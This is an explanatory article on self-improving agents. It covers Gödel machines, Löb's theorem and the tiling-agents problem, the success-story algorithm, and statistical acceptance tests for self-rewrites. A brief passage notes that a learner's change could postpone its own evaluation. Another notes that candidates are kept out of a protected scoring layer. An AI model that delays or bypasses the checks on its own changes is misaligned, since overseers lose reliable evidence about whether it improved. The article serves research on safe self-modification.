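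With a single test, the machine doesn't need a separate method at each level, but its proof must cover the consequences for every level. To show that a faster searcher is worth having, the machine must prove something about the rewrites that searcher will accept. Löb's theorem limits how far a formal system can rely on its own proofs, which restricts the natural argument that these rewrites will be good because the machine will have proved them good.

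### What the proof has to rule out

An invented example shows how much a proof may have to cover. A machine has 10<sup>9</sup> steps left, and its present code earns 1 reward per 1,000 steps. A candidate rewrite would take 10<sup>5</sup> steps, during which the machine would earn nothing. The new code would then earn 1 reward per 500 steps.

Switching now yields (10<sup>9</sup> − 10<sup>5</sup>)/500, or 1,999,800. Never switching yields 1,000,000. If the machine makes the same switch *d* steps later, it earns *d*/1,000 during the delay instead of *d*/500, so its total is *d*/1,000 lower. A delay of a million steps reduces the total by 1,000. If the machine has already proved how much each version earns, these comparisons take only simple arithmetic.

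However, the alternative in the target theorem is to continue searching, which might lead to a better rewrite. Suppose the search would find one after *d* more steps, and that it also takes 10<sup>5</sup> steps but earns 1 reward per 250. Continuing would then yield 3,999,600 − 3*d*/1,000. If the present candidate deletes the proof searcher, the machine can't make the better rewrite after switching, so switching now is better only if *d* is more than 666.6 million. The proof therefore has to show that the search wouldn't find such a rewrite during the next two-thirds of the machine's life. The machine could find out by running the search, but that would take just as long.

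The task is much easier if the candidate leaves the proof searcher unchanged. The machine can then still find the better rewrite after switching, but 10<sup>5</sup> steps later than it would without switching. Switching now yields 3,999,200 − *d*/500 in total, which is more than continuing yields if *d* is above 400,000. The proof therefore only has to rule out finding the better rewrite in the next 400,000 steps, or the next 400 if the first rewrite took 100 steps instead of 10<sup>5</sup>. The proof also needs an upper limit on how good a later rewrite could be. If a later rewrite could earn 1 reward per 10 steps, the proof would have to cover the next 10 million steps instead of 400,000.

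Schmidhuber also expects limited rewrites to be easier to justify than total ones. He imagines an agent whose fridge is empty at 8 p.m., half an hour before the shops close. It has no time to work out the best route, but it should be able to prove that leaving now is better than staying hungry, and it can plan the details later. For this example he relaxes the target theorem by replacing > with ≥, so the machine also accepts changes that it can prove are no worse than making no change.

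A proof also only has to show which utility is higher, without calculating either exactly. If a rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine and takes a negligible part of the machine's life, a rough bound may be enough. Schmidhuber suggests other small rewrites that change how the policy and the proof searcher share the processor, try proofs in a different order, or add useful theorems to the axioms. At the other extreme, a machine with a 100-year life might prove that it should spend ten years building faster hardware.

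In some cases the whole proof is short. Schmidhuber describes a machine that starts with AIXI(*t*,*l*) as its policy, in an environment where the best behaviour is to press a lever for ever. The policy's long set-up phase earns no reward, and with suitable axioms the machine can quickly prove that it should abandon the set-up and press the lever, although such axioms come close to giving it the answer.

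### Limits and replies

Kurt Gödel, after whom Schmidhuber named the machine, proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine may therefore have to ignore some rewrites that would improve it, because it could never prove that they would, even with unlimited time. Schmidhuber accepts this and adds that, for some environments and utility functions, the machine can never prove any target theorem.

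Schmidhuber's *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (2009) lists Rice's theorem among the limits. The theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Whether one program is better than another generally depends on what they compute, so no general procedure can recognise improvements. Zhang and colleagues also prove that improvement is undecidable in general.

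Schmidhuber replies that Rice's theorem covers functions with infinitely many possible inputs, while a machine with a finite lifetime encounters only finitely many events. Researchers also routinely prove useful things about particular programs, which the theorem doesn't prevent. Both points are correct, but a finite lifetime makes the question answerable only in principle, because going through every possible course of events would take far longer than that lifetime.

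Time is probably the tighter limit in practice. Suppose the machine in the example spends half of its remaining 10<sup>9</sup> steps on proof search, and each instruction bit halves a technique's probability. The machine then has time for 27 phases of universal search. In that time, a proof technique that needs 1,000 steps can finish only if it is at most 17 bits long, or about two characters of text. The designer can help by giving promising techniques a higher starting probability or by supplying useful theorems as axioms. Schmidhuber ends his paper by asking which theorems these should be.

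Schmidhuber also argues that formal proof can work in an uncertain world. The machine can prove statements about expected reward, just as researchers prove theorems about learning methods in random environments. For hardware that makes errors, he suggests a version in which theorems hold only with some probability. Proofs therefore don't require certainty about the future, but people still have to write environment axioms that are both true and strong enough to be useful.

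Schmidhuber also replies that if nobody can prove that a rewrite is useful, then humans cannot do much either. That holds for people who insist on proof, but engineers adopt many changes because the changes did well in tests, as DeepMind did with new versions of AlphaGo Zero. A Gödel machine could use such results as observations, but it would still need axioms from which it could prove that good past results make higher future reward likely.

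Michael Zhang, a PhD student in Toronto, objects that assuming a searcher able to compute expected utility "almost feels like cheating". He argues that if a Gödel machine would amount to general artificial intelligence, building one must be at least as hard. Schmidhuber does specify a searcher rather than just assuming one, and it need not compute the utilities exactly. But he guarantees its speed only up to a constant factor, and a searcher fast enough to be useful would already have to be very good at reasoning about programs.

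### Attempts to build one

Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2011) wrote in *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* that, to their knowledge, nobody had fully implemented the machine. Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, was working on an implementation, which had exposed gaps in the original specification. The utility function summed rewards over future time steps, which was awkward to program. The target theorem mentioned *switchbit* but not the rewrite it triggered. It was also unclear how the memory should represent the environment and its probabilities.

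Their solution uses continuations, a tool from programming languages. A continuation is an explicit record of what a program will do next, expanded only as far as necessary. For example, it might consist of running procedure A and then either C or D, depending on the result of B. The revised utility function, *u*<sub>*s̄*</sub>(*s*, *c*), is the expected future reward from running continuation *c* on memory state *s*. It adds the reward in the current state to the expected utility of whatever state and continuation come next, and it ends when nothing is left to run. The new target theorem names both options:

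*u*<sub>*s̄*</sub>(*s*, {wait until *t*; run *switchprog*}) > *u*<sub>*s̄*</sub>(*s*, {run the scheduler})

The scheduler is the code that alternates between the policy and the proof searcher, so running it means carrying on as before. The subscript *s̄* stands for the machine's current state, which supplies the utility function for both sides of the comparison. If it didn't, a rewrite could change the utility function and then pass the test by the new standard.

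Steunebrink and Schmidhuber describe two ways to look for a rewrite that satisfies this inequality. The machine can derive theorems from the axioms until one has the right form, as in the original design. It can also start from a plausible candidate, such as a standard trick for speeding up code, and run both continuations on a copy of its memory until it can show which side is larger or the time *t* has passed. The second method avoids a blind search through theorems, but the machine can't run a copy through the rest of its life before *t*, so it still needs an argument about the part it hasn't run.

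They also claim that adding a proof searcher to an existing program is always harmless, because if the searcher takes half of the processing time, a computer twice as fast makes up for the loss. But without the searcher, the original program would also run twice as fast on that computer, so the searcher still uses half the available computing power until it finds an improvement.

By 2013, Steunebrink had built a platform for such a machine, called Sleight, but not the machine itself. He described it in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment organisation that was collaborating with him. Sleight runs programs that can inspect and change their own code, their variables and the record of which procedures are under way. It divides its work into very small blocks and lets a program examine itself between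 any two of them, which gives about 50 million opportunities a second on an ordinary desktop computer. Even a program that cripples itself can't crash the platform.

Sleight also has a practical way to avoid endless levels of interpreters. In some earlier designs, each program runs on an interpreter, which runs on another interpreter above it, and so on in an endless tower. To change how it runs, a program moves up a level. Sleight has only one interpreter and a stack of saved interpreter states, and it imitates a move up or down by taking a state off the stack or adding one. Steunebrink calls this a "reflective bungalow".

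The proof side was much less advanced. Steunebrink was still encoding the rules by which Sleight runs programs in a form that a program on Sleight could reason about, and he mentioned Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle. He also didn't know how well existing automated provers would work. They normally reason about something that stays fixed, but here they would have to prove statements about running code that included the prover.

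Steunebrink doubted that someone could simply program a Gödel machine, start it and wait for results, and he was also working on systems that grow from a small initial program through experience. In the same year, *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson et al., 2013), which Steunebrink and Schmidhuber co-authored, described the design of a machine that gets better at pursuing its goals by building models of itself and its environment as it works.

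More recent systems that change themselves mostly do without proof. According to a 2026 review by Zhang and colleagues of self-improving systems built on language models, practical systems rely on statistical estimates or benchmark scores, even when they have "Gödel" in their names. Zhang and colleagues judge that no deployed system has convincingly improved its own ability to improve. They also prove that their self-simulating program is equivalent to a Gödel machine in a certain formal sense, but the program is a mathematical construction, not a working system. Their review covers language-model systems, so it doesn't settle whether anyone has used a modern automated prover to approve rewrites in a different kind of program.

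## Whether an agent can prove that its successor is trustworthy

A Gödel machine that replaces its proof searcher can't check in advance every rewrite the new searcher will accept, because the new searcher is worth having only if it finds rewrites the old one would have missed. In a 2013 draft for MIRI, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff made it a requirement that a parent program be able to approve a child program without predicting exactly what the child will do. They called this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued that nobody can predict in detail what a more intelligent mind will do. *Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) discusses the same problem for agents whose future versions may be far more intelligent than they are.

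If a parent and child use the same proof system, the parent can't prove that whatever the child proves is true. The parent therefore can't complete the natural argument for approving the child, which is that the child acts only when it has proved that the action is safe, and whatever it proves is true, so its actions are safe.

### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal system that includes arithmetic, and let □φ stand for "there is a proof of φ in T". T can express this statement because numbers can encode proofs. Martin Löb published the following theorem in 1955:

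If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

In other words, T can show that a proof of φ would make φ true only if T can prove φ anyway. The argument goes as follows:

1. Construct a sentence *L* that is equivalent to □*L* → φ, or "if T proves *L*, then φ". A sentence can refer to itself in much the same way as a program can print its own code.
2. Suppose T proves *L*. Then it proves □*L* → φ, which is equivalent to *L*. It also proves □*L*, because checking a finished proof is a mechanical calculation. Together these give φ. All of this reasoning is simple enough to carry out within T, so T proves □*L* → □φ.
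3. By assumption, T proves □φ → φ. With step 2, it therefore proves □*L* → φ.
4. This is equivalent to *L*, so T proves *L*, and hence also □*L*.
5. Steps 3 and 4 together give φ.

If φ is the false statement 0 = 1, then □φ → φ amounts to "T is consistent". A system that proves its own consistency therefore proves 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The limit applies even if every theorem of T is true.

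### Why a parent can't approve a child like itself

Suppose a parent that reasons in T considers a child that takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe.

1. From the child's code, the parent can prove that if the child takes action *a*, then □safe(*a*).
2. To approve the child, it has to prove that if the child takes action *a*, then safe(*a*).
3. To get from one to the other, it needs □safe(*a*) → safe(*a*) for every action the child might take.
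4. By Löb's theorem, if T proves this for an action, it also proves that the action is safe. T would therefore prove every action safe, including harmful ones.

This is the Löbian obstacle. If T is reliable, the parent can't use this argument to approve a child that reasons exactly as it does. The parent could still approve any single action after checking the child's proof, but it has no general guarantee in advance.

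*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) analyses an agent with a default action, called the fallback. A component that the agent doesn't fully trust can suggest another action, together with a proof in a formal theory T that its expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent takes the suggested action if the proof is valid. Anyone who believes the theorems of T can see that this agent does at least as well as its fallback. But if the suggestion is to adopt new code with the same design, the agent needs to make the same argument about the new code, and it can't do so in T. Adding an axiom that whatever T proves is true would make matters worse, because by Löb's theorem T would then prove that the new fallback is the worst of all possible policies.

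The parent can approve a child that uses a weaker proof system. Let T<sub>0</sub> be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. T<sub>1</sub> adds axioms stating that whatever T<sub>0</sub> proves is true, T<sub>2</sub> does the same for T<sub>1</sub>, and so on. A parent that uses T<sub>7</sub> can approve a child that uses T<sub>6</sub>, because the parent's axioms state that whatever T<sub>6</sub> proves is true. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, since the child's proofs are in a different system. The child can in turn approve a successor that uses T<sub>5</sub>, but after seven rewrites the agent is down to T<sub>0</sub> and can't justify another rewrite in this way.

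A machine that started at T<sub>1,000,000</sub> could still run out of levels quickly, because in Fallenstein and Soares's model, leaving the code unchanged also counts as choosing a successor. At a thousand such choices a second, it would use up a million levels in under 17 minutes. Starting above all the finite levels doesn't help either, because the system could approve a child at any finite level, but that child would have only a finite number of levels left.

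A child one level below its parent uses a weaker proof system, so it may also be unable to solve problems that its parent could. The hydra game illustrates this. A player cuts heads off a tree-shaped monster, which grows new ones according to fixed rules, and the player always wins eventually, whatever the order of the cuts. Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, can prove this for any particular height of hydra but not for all heights at once. A system with the extra axioms that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true can prove the general statement.

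### The procrastination paradox

Too much trust in a successor also causes problems. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is that someone or something presses a certain button, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it will be in exactly the same position at the next step, with the same code.

In the procrastination paradox, the agent reasons that if it does nothing now, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that waiting again is fine. It concludes that the button will eventually be pressed in both cases, so it waits. Every later version relies on the next one's reasoning in the same way, so the agent never presses the button.

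An agent that uses plain ZFC avoids the paradox because the Löbian obstacle prevents it from proving that its next version's proofs are true. It therefore can't justify waiting, and it presses the button. An axiom that lets the agent rely on its successor's proofs removes this protection. Any repair has to let the agent trust its successors enough to approve sensible rewrites, but not so much that it puts off its task forever.

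### Partial repairs and what they give up

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for a way for agents to keep approving successors indefinitely without the proof systems getting weaker. One idea is a numbered series of systems in which T<sub>0</sub> has an axiom that T<sub>1</sub>'s proofs are reliable, T<sub>1</sub> has one for T<sub>2</sub>, and so on. The simplest form of this idea fails. Raising every index by one turns a proof in T<sub>0</sub> into a proof in T<sub>1</sub>, and T<sub>0</sub> can prove this. Since T<sub>0</sub> has an axiom that T<sub>1</sub>'s proofs are reliable, it can conclude that its own proofs are reliable too, and by Löb's theorem it then proves every statement.

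Their repair attaches a condition to each axiom. T<sub>*n*</sub> may rely on T<sub>*n*+1</sub> only if the number *n* does not encode a proof of a contradiction in a stronger theory, such as set theory. A simple calculation can check this for any particular *n*, and if set theory is consistent, the condition always holds. But a system based on Peano arithmetic can't prove that it always holds, so it can't raise all the indices at once. Parent and child can then be equally strong, and the sequence never ends. The drawback is that T<sub>0</sub> can prove that the condition must fail somewhere, and therefore that set theory is inconsistent, which hardly any mathematician believes.

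Another construction, called parametric polymorphism, lets parent and child use the same system. It adds a symbol *k* for a whole number of unspecified size. If *k* is greater than zero and the system proves a statement about *k*, then the statement is true with *k* − 1 in place of *k*. When a child proves that an action is safe for *k* steps, its parent can conclude that the action is safe for at least *k* − 1 steps. Reasoning outside the system, designers can show that *k* may be as large as they like, but the agent can't even prove that *k* is positive. It's also unclear what *k* would mean to the agent.

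Fallenstein and Soares consider a later construction by Fallenstein more promising: an infinite sequence of systems that prove only true statements, in which each T<sub>*n*</sub> can rely on T<sub>*n*+1</sub> for statements of a restricted form. Such a statement must claim that something holds up to every time limit, and a computer must be able to check the claim for each limit. "The AI does not destroy the world" fits this form in a computable environment, because a computer can check it for the first hundred steps, the first thousand and so on. "Something eventually presses the button" does not fit, because no period without a press, however long, shows that the statement is false.

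An agent that maximises total reward can use this construction if it discounts later rewards by amounts it can compute. After enough steps, the total remaining reward is too small to change which of two actions is better, so the agent can compare them using only claims about finite periods. The agent can then justify any number of rewrites, but only for goals of this kind. Fallenstein and Soares still described a fully satisfying solution as an open problem.

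### Does the obstacle block a Gödel machine?

Fallenstein and Soares describe a Gödel machine as an agent whose fallback is to continue as a Gödel machine. They conclude that a Gödel machine that rewrites itself into another with the same proof system can't first prove that the new machine's system is consistent, because it can't prove this about its own.

They also argue that comparing the rewrite with continuing to search doesn't solve the problem. To prove the target theorem, the machine needs an upper limit on what further search could achieve, but it can't rule out that its own proof system is inconsistent. An inconsistent system can prove anything, so the machine might later accept a rewrite because of a worthless proof, and that rewrite might by luck be the best possible one. The machine therefore can't show that switching now is better than continuing to search.

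However, a comparison can sometimes replace a proof that the successor is trustworthy. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, a post on LessWrong, illustrates this with a small game. A program X must say whether it would like some chocolate and, when shown the code of another program Y, whether it accepts Y as its successor. X wins if it says yes to chocolate, and so does every successor it accepts, every successor they accept, and so on. X can find out whether Peano arithmetic proves any given statement.

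Suppose X always answers yes to chocolate and accepts Y if there is a proof that Y wins. X then rejects an exact copy of itself. To prove that X wins, Peano arithmetic would have to prove that every program with such a proof actually wins, which Löb's theorem rules out.

Suppose instead that X accepts Y if there is a proof of "if X wins, then Y wins". X now accepts itself, but it also accepts every program that loses. By the rules of the game, if X wins and accepts Y, then Y wins. A proof of "if X wins, then Y wins" would make X accept Y, which would make the statement true. Peano arithmetic can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it proves the statement itself, for every Y.

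A more careful comparison works, in which X accepts Y if there is a proof that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X. A program that refuses the chocolate loses in one step, a program that accepts such a program loses in two, and so on. X can't lose in one step, so no successor it accepts can either. X therefore can't lose in two steps, so its successors can't, and the same argument continues for any number of steps. X accepts itself and every program that provably wins. The argument assumes that Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, but the designer makes this assumption and X never has to prove it.

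The target theorem might give a Gödel machine a similar advantage. Suppose a rewrite speeds up part of the policy and leaves the proof searcher alone. The same searcher then runs whether or not the machine switches, so a lucky mistake by the searcher could help the machine in both cases. The machine might therefore be able to prove that the faster policy is better without proving that the searcher is reliable. But a faster policy also changes the timing and the contents of memory, which may lead the searcher to different proofs, and the machine's proof would have to account for this.

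A comparison of this kind also favours the existing code, because the machine keeps its present proof searcher by default and never has to prove that it is reliable. The machine could accept a faster searcher if it could prove that this searcher accepts exactly the same rewrites. A searcher with a different but equally reliable proof system is much harder to justify, since the machine would need to establish that the new system's theorems are true. Two Gödel machines that started with different but equally good proof systems might each keep their own and reject the other's.

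Fallenstein and Soares show that their argument for approving successors doesn't carry over to Gödel machines, but they don't show that a Gödel machine can never rewrite itself. Schmidhuber's example of the lever seems to be an exception. If the machine can prove that pressing the lever earns the highest possible reward at every step, any delay loses reward, so switching now is better than continuing to search, whatever the searcher might later accept. The obstacle is most serious for rewrites that replace the proof searcher with one that can prove more, which are also the ones that would improve the search most.

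A designer could also avoid the problem by preventing the machine from rewriting its proof searcher. A fixed searcher that replaces only the policy never has to evaluate another searcher, and it might still find many ways to speed up the policy. As with Hutter's HSEARCH, though, none of these changes would speed up the search for proofs.

### Trust based on probabilities

An agent could also accept a successor that is very likely to be good, without requiring a proof. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, according to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025). He did not show that a probabilistic agent would trust its successors, and avoiding Löb's theorem isn't enough to ensure that it would. Paul Christiano and colleagues designed a system that uses probabilities partly to get round the obstacle, but Fallenstein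 and Soares report that it suffers from the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

Demski and colleagues define an agent as trusting a later version of itself if it would not prefer to modify that version, given the chance. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them, so they repeat from one version to the next like tiles on a floor.

Agents that maximise expected utility in the usual way can fail this test. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay on heads can expect to gain $45 on average. Once the coin has landed heads, paying loses $10, so an agent that takes the result into account refuses. Before the toss, that agent would therefore want to modify its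 later self so that it pays. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, avoids this conflict by having the agent choose the action it would have wanted to commit to beforehand. A UDT agent pays on heads, so it has no reason to modify its later self.

UDT 1.1, a version of updateless decision theory, chooses a complete policy at once, with a response to every possible observation. Demski and colleagues prove that this agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification if utility depends only on how the agent ends up behaving. The proof is short because every self-modifying policy has an equivalent that behaves identically without self-modification. But this agent has already planned all its future responses, so it doesn't need to trust a later version whose choices it can't predict.

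UDT 1.0 chooses each response separately, which is closer to the Vingean principle, but its choices can fail to fit together. Suppose the agent has to press a red or a green button twice, with no memory of its first choice when it makes the second. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its other choice is red, then red has the higher expected payoff. Such an agent could gain by forcing itself to press green. To rule out cases like this, Demski and colleagues make five assumptions:

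| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Fine-grained fairness | Forcing a later response is worth the same as only pretending to force it and then giving that response anyway |
| Limited self-modification | Each modification fixes the response to one other observation and can't force further modifications |
| Faith in joint argmax | The agent expects its later choice of the best response to be worth at least as much as the best response it could specify now |
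| Action coordination | The later response that is best by itself is also part of the best combination with the present action |
| Knowledge of the decision procedure | The agent is certain that it will choose by UDT 1.0, without knowing which actions it will choose |

Under these assumptions, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself. Forcing a particular later response can't be worth more than forcing the best one, and the agent expects to do at least as well by leaving the choice open.

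Demski and colleagues present their results as mathematical sketches and call the limits on self-modification severe. They compare faith in joint argmax to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. The agent must estimate the value of its later actions as accurately as if it could predict them. The proof also requires probabilities about the agent's own probabilities, and the paper does not work out how to handle these consistently.

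The result also leaves out speed, the main reason for improving a search procedure. The fairness assumption makes the value of an action independent of how the agent chose it, so a rewrite that reaches the same decision in a thousandth of the time gains nothing. An agent with limited computing power could have a good reason to make that rewrite. The theorem also applies whatever the agent's goal is, so under the same assumptions an agent with a harmful goal would have no reason to change that goal.

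For agents with limited computing power, Demski and colleagues propose building on logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Its early probabilities can be almost arbitrary because the agent has had little time to think. This is a problem for updateless decision theory (UDT), which relies on what the agent would have wanted at the start. Demski and colleagues conjecture that extra conditions on these probabilities would lead to a more realistic theorem, but they have not proved one.

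*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up manuscript, weakens the strongest of the five assumptions. If the agent's later choice is worth up to ε less than the assumption requires, a self-modifying action can look better than the best alternative by at most ε. It also covers an agent that repeatedly makes the same kind of decision and learns what its options are worth. Under further conditions on how the agent learns and how its choices affect each other, its average preference for self-modification over all rounds approaches zero.

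An average can approach zero even if serious mistakes never stop. An agent that badly misjudges a modification in rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on makes only seven such mistakes in its first million rounds, but any one of them could lead to a rewrite that it can't undo. As Demski and colleagues note, an agent also can't learn from experience how good a permanent change is, because at any given time it has seen only part of the consequences.

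## Accepting changes on measured evidence

An agent that can't prove that a change is useful can try it, measure the results and undo the change if the results are poor. Schmidhuber's group built such learners in the 1990s, before he designed the Gödel machine. They judge changes by measured results, so a useless change can pass the test by luck.

### The success-story algorithm

In *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997) describe a learner that runs once and never restarts, so it can't compare the same period with and without a change. For each past change, it has a single measurement of long-term usefulness, the average reward per step since the change. This average includes reward from later changes that the earlier one made possible. The steps include time spent on learning and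 testing, so a slow learning method lowers the average.

Before each change, the learner saves whatever it is about to alter on a stack, with the newest entry on top. From time to time it runs the success-story algorithm:

1. It calculates the reward per step since the latest surviving change, and the reward per step since the surviving change before that. If there is no earlier change, it uses the average since the start of its life.
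2. If the rate since the latest change is higher, it keeps all the surviving changes and carries on.
3. Otherwise it undoes the latest change, removes it from the stack and returns to step 1.

Let *R*(*t*) be the total reward up to the present step *t*, and let *t*<sub>1</sub>, *t*<sub>2</sub>, …, *t<sub>V</sub>* be the times of the surviving changes. After each run of the algorithm, they satisfy

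*R*(*t*)/*t* < (*R*(*t*) − *R*(*t*<sub>1</sub>))/(*t* − *t*<sub>1</sub>) < (*R*(*t*) − *R*(*t*<sub>2</sub>))/(*t* − *t*<sub>2</sub>) < … < (*R*(*t*) − *R*(*t<sub>V</sub>*))/(*t* − *t<sub>V</sub>*)

Suppose a learner has made three changes, at steps 200, 500 and 600, and runs the algorithm at step 1,000. The outcome depends on how much it has earned in the last 400 steps:

| Starting point | Total reward by then | Reward per step since, if the last 400 steps earned 200 | Reward per step since, if they earned 40 |
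|---|---|---|---|
| Start of life | 0 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| First change (step 200) | 20 | 0.375 | 0.175 |
| Second change (step 500) | 80 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Third change (step 600) | 120 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

If the last 400 steps earned 200, the rates rise down the column and the algorithm keeps all three changes. If they earned only 40, the algorithm undoes the third change because 0.1 is less than 0.16, then undoes the second because 0.16 is less than 0.175. It keeps the first because 0.175 is more than 0.16.

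The second change may have been good, since the learner earned 0.4 per step in the 100 steps after it, its best rate up to then. The algorithm can't determine whether the later drop came from the second change, the third or a harder environment. A lucky run of rewards can also keep a useless change in place, but only temporarily, because the change has to pass again at every later evaluation. Schmidhuber and colleagues assume that whatever has survived so far will remain useful until there is evidence against it. They don't guarantee that the learner will find the best policy or improve at any particular rate.

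One test of the success-story algorithm used adaptive Levin search, which raises the probability of each successful program by a fixed rate. A simulated agent had to find up to seven goals in a maze, and the set of goals grew harder over time. When the search kept what it had learned from one set to the next, the success-story algorithm cut the total from 1.82 million steps to 873,000. By the end, 63 changes had survived, compared with 996 in a run that never undid anything. After the fifth goal, the search strongly favoured programs like the one that had just worked, which made the sixth goal harder to find. As time passed without reward, the algorithm undid some of the changes that caused this preference, and the search sped up. The algorithm also made adaptive Levin search less sensitive to the learning rate, since many of the larger rates failed altogether without it.

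Another of their learners wrote its own changes. Its policy was a table of probabilities for simple instructions, one of which raised probabilities in the same table, so the learner could change how it changed itself. It learned five functions of increasing difficulty, from *x* + *y* to (*x* + *y* − *z*)<sup>8</sup>. The last one took about 10<sup>8</sup> trials, while the group estimated that random search would need 10<sup>17</sup>. Only about 200 of its roughly 500,000 self-modifications remained at the end. It used the self-modifying instruction much more often early on than near the end, when it had little left to learn. Much of the gain over random search probably came from presenting the tasks in order of difficulty, and the experiment doesn't separate this from the effect of self-modification.

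The design also lets such a learner influence when the next evaluation happens. Schmidhuber (2011), in *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm*, presents this as an advantage, because the learner can learn to wait until its reward statistics are reliable. However, a change can also postpone its own test. The rule that compares the rates is outside the policy, and the learner can't alter it.

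### Why the best score is usually too high

An agent that works on repeatable tasks can compare many rewrites, as language-model agents that edit their own code often do with benchmarks. If the agent keeps the rewrite with the highest of many scores, that score is likely to be partly due to luck.

Suppose an agent solves 50% of tasks and generates 50 rewrites of itself, all exactly as good as the original. It scores each on 60 tasks. The standard error of a score, which is the typical size of its random error, is √(0.5 × 0.5/60), or about 6.5 percentage points. The best of 50 such scores is on average about 2.2 standard errors above the true value, so the winning rewrite will score around 64% and appear about 14 points better than it is.

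An ordinary significance test doesn't help if the agent applies it to every rewrite. A test that passes a useless change 5% of the time has about a 92% chance of passing at least one of 50 useless changes, if the results are independent.

If the agent records the inflated 64% as the level to beat, it will usually reject a later rewrite that really solves 60% of tasks, even though that is a real gain of ten points over the current version.

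Scoring each rewrite on more tasks would reduce the error, but slowly. The agent would need about 12,700 tasks for each of the 50 rewrites to cut the expected overestimate from 14 points to one. Choosing a winner on the first 60 tasks and then testing only that winner on new ones takes far fewer evaluations. The winner's earlier luck has no effect on the new tasks, so its expected score on them is 50%.

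### A budget for mistakes

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, turn this separation into a complete acceptance test. They published the design in October 2025 and later revised it substantially. The proposer can be any method that generates candidates, and the procedure for each candidate is as follows:

1. The system tries out candidates on development data, as often as it likes, and selects one.
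2. It freezes the candidate, the current version, the scoring rule and the test, so that nothing can change once the results start to arrive.
3. It opens a numbered confirmation test and sets aside an error allowance for it. This is the highest probability with which the test may accept a candidate that is no better than the current version.
4. It draws new tasks and runs both versions on each of them. It installs the candidate only if the results pass the test at the level of that allowance.
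5. It records the allowance as spent, even if the candidate failed or the test broke off, and continues from whichever version is now in place.

If the allowances α<sub>1</sub>, α<sub>2</sub>, α<sub>3</sub>, … add up to at most δ, the probability of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement is at most δ, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. The candidates can depend on all earlier results, as long as each test is valid given those results.

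One way to divide a total of 5% among the tests is to halve the allowance each time. The first test gets 2.5%, the second 1.25%, the third 0.625%, and the sum never exceeds 5% however many tests follow. By the tenth test, the allowance is about 0.005%. Wu and colleagues mostly use δ/[*k*(*k* + 1)] for test number *k*. This also starts at 2.5% but falls more slowly, to about 0.045% at the tenth test.

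A stricter test needs more evidence, but the amount grows slowly. One formula gives a number of paired comparisons that is always enough. For an 80% chance of accepting a change that raises the score by five points, that number is about 8,100 in the first test of the halving schedule and 15,600 in the tenth. It has not quite doubled, while the allowance has shrunk by a factor of 512. Both comparison counts are large for an agent that takes minutes or hours over each task, although a sharper test can often use fewer.

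If the scoring rule and the source of tasks stay the same, the probability that every accepted change raises the true score is at least 1 − δ. This guarantee is much weaker than a Gödel machine's target theorem, because the test only compares two frozen programs on one score. A change that leaves the score unchanged but makes later improvements easier to find would fail the test. The success-story algorithm would eventually credit such a change with the reward from those improvements.

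The scoring code, the confirmation data, the test and the record of used allowances form a protected layer that candidates can't change or bypass. Self-reference therefore stops at this layer, unlike in a Gödel machine. A new scoring rule needs a separate justification.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the statistics are not new. In 2021, Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon studied rules for approving updates to medical software, including a problem called bio-creep, in which small losses add up. If a regulator accepts any update that is at most one point worse than the previous version, 20 approvals can make the software 20 points worse. The Statistical Gödel Machine avoids this by requiring evidence that each change is a strict improvement.

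### What the caution costs

In their first experiment, Wu and colleagues used a small numerical problem where they could calculate the true value of every change. A program estimated 36 integrals by dividing each into intervals, and its score was the share of estimates within a set tolerance. Candidates changed the number of intervals. The group ran 2,000 trials of 40 rounds with each acceptance rule:

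| Acceptance rule | Runs that accepted a non-improving change | Final score | Paired comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept after a quick screen on 8 tasks | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Confirm each candidate at a fixed 5% | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Confirm within a total budget of 5% | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

Confirmation eliminated the observed errors, but it took almost nine times as many comparisons as the quick screen and raised the final score by less than two points. The total budget had no advantage over a fixed 5% for each test. With a stricter tolerance, the quick screen also made no mistakes and reached the same final score as the other methods with about a third of the comparisons. Confirmation is therefore worth the extra comparisons mainly when quick tests are often wrong.

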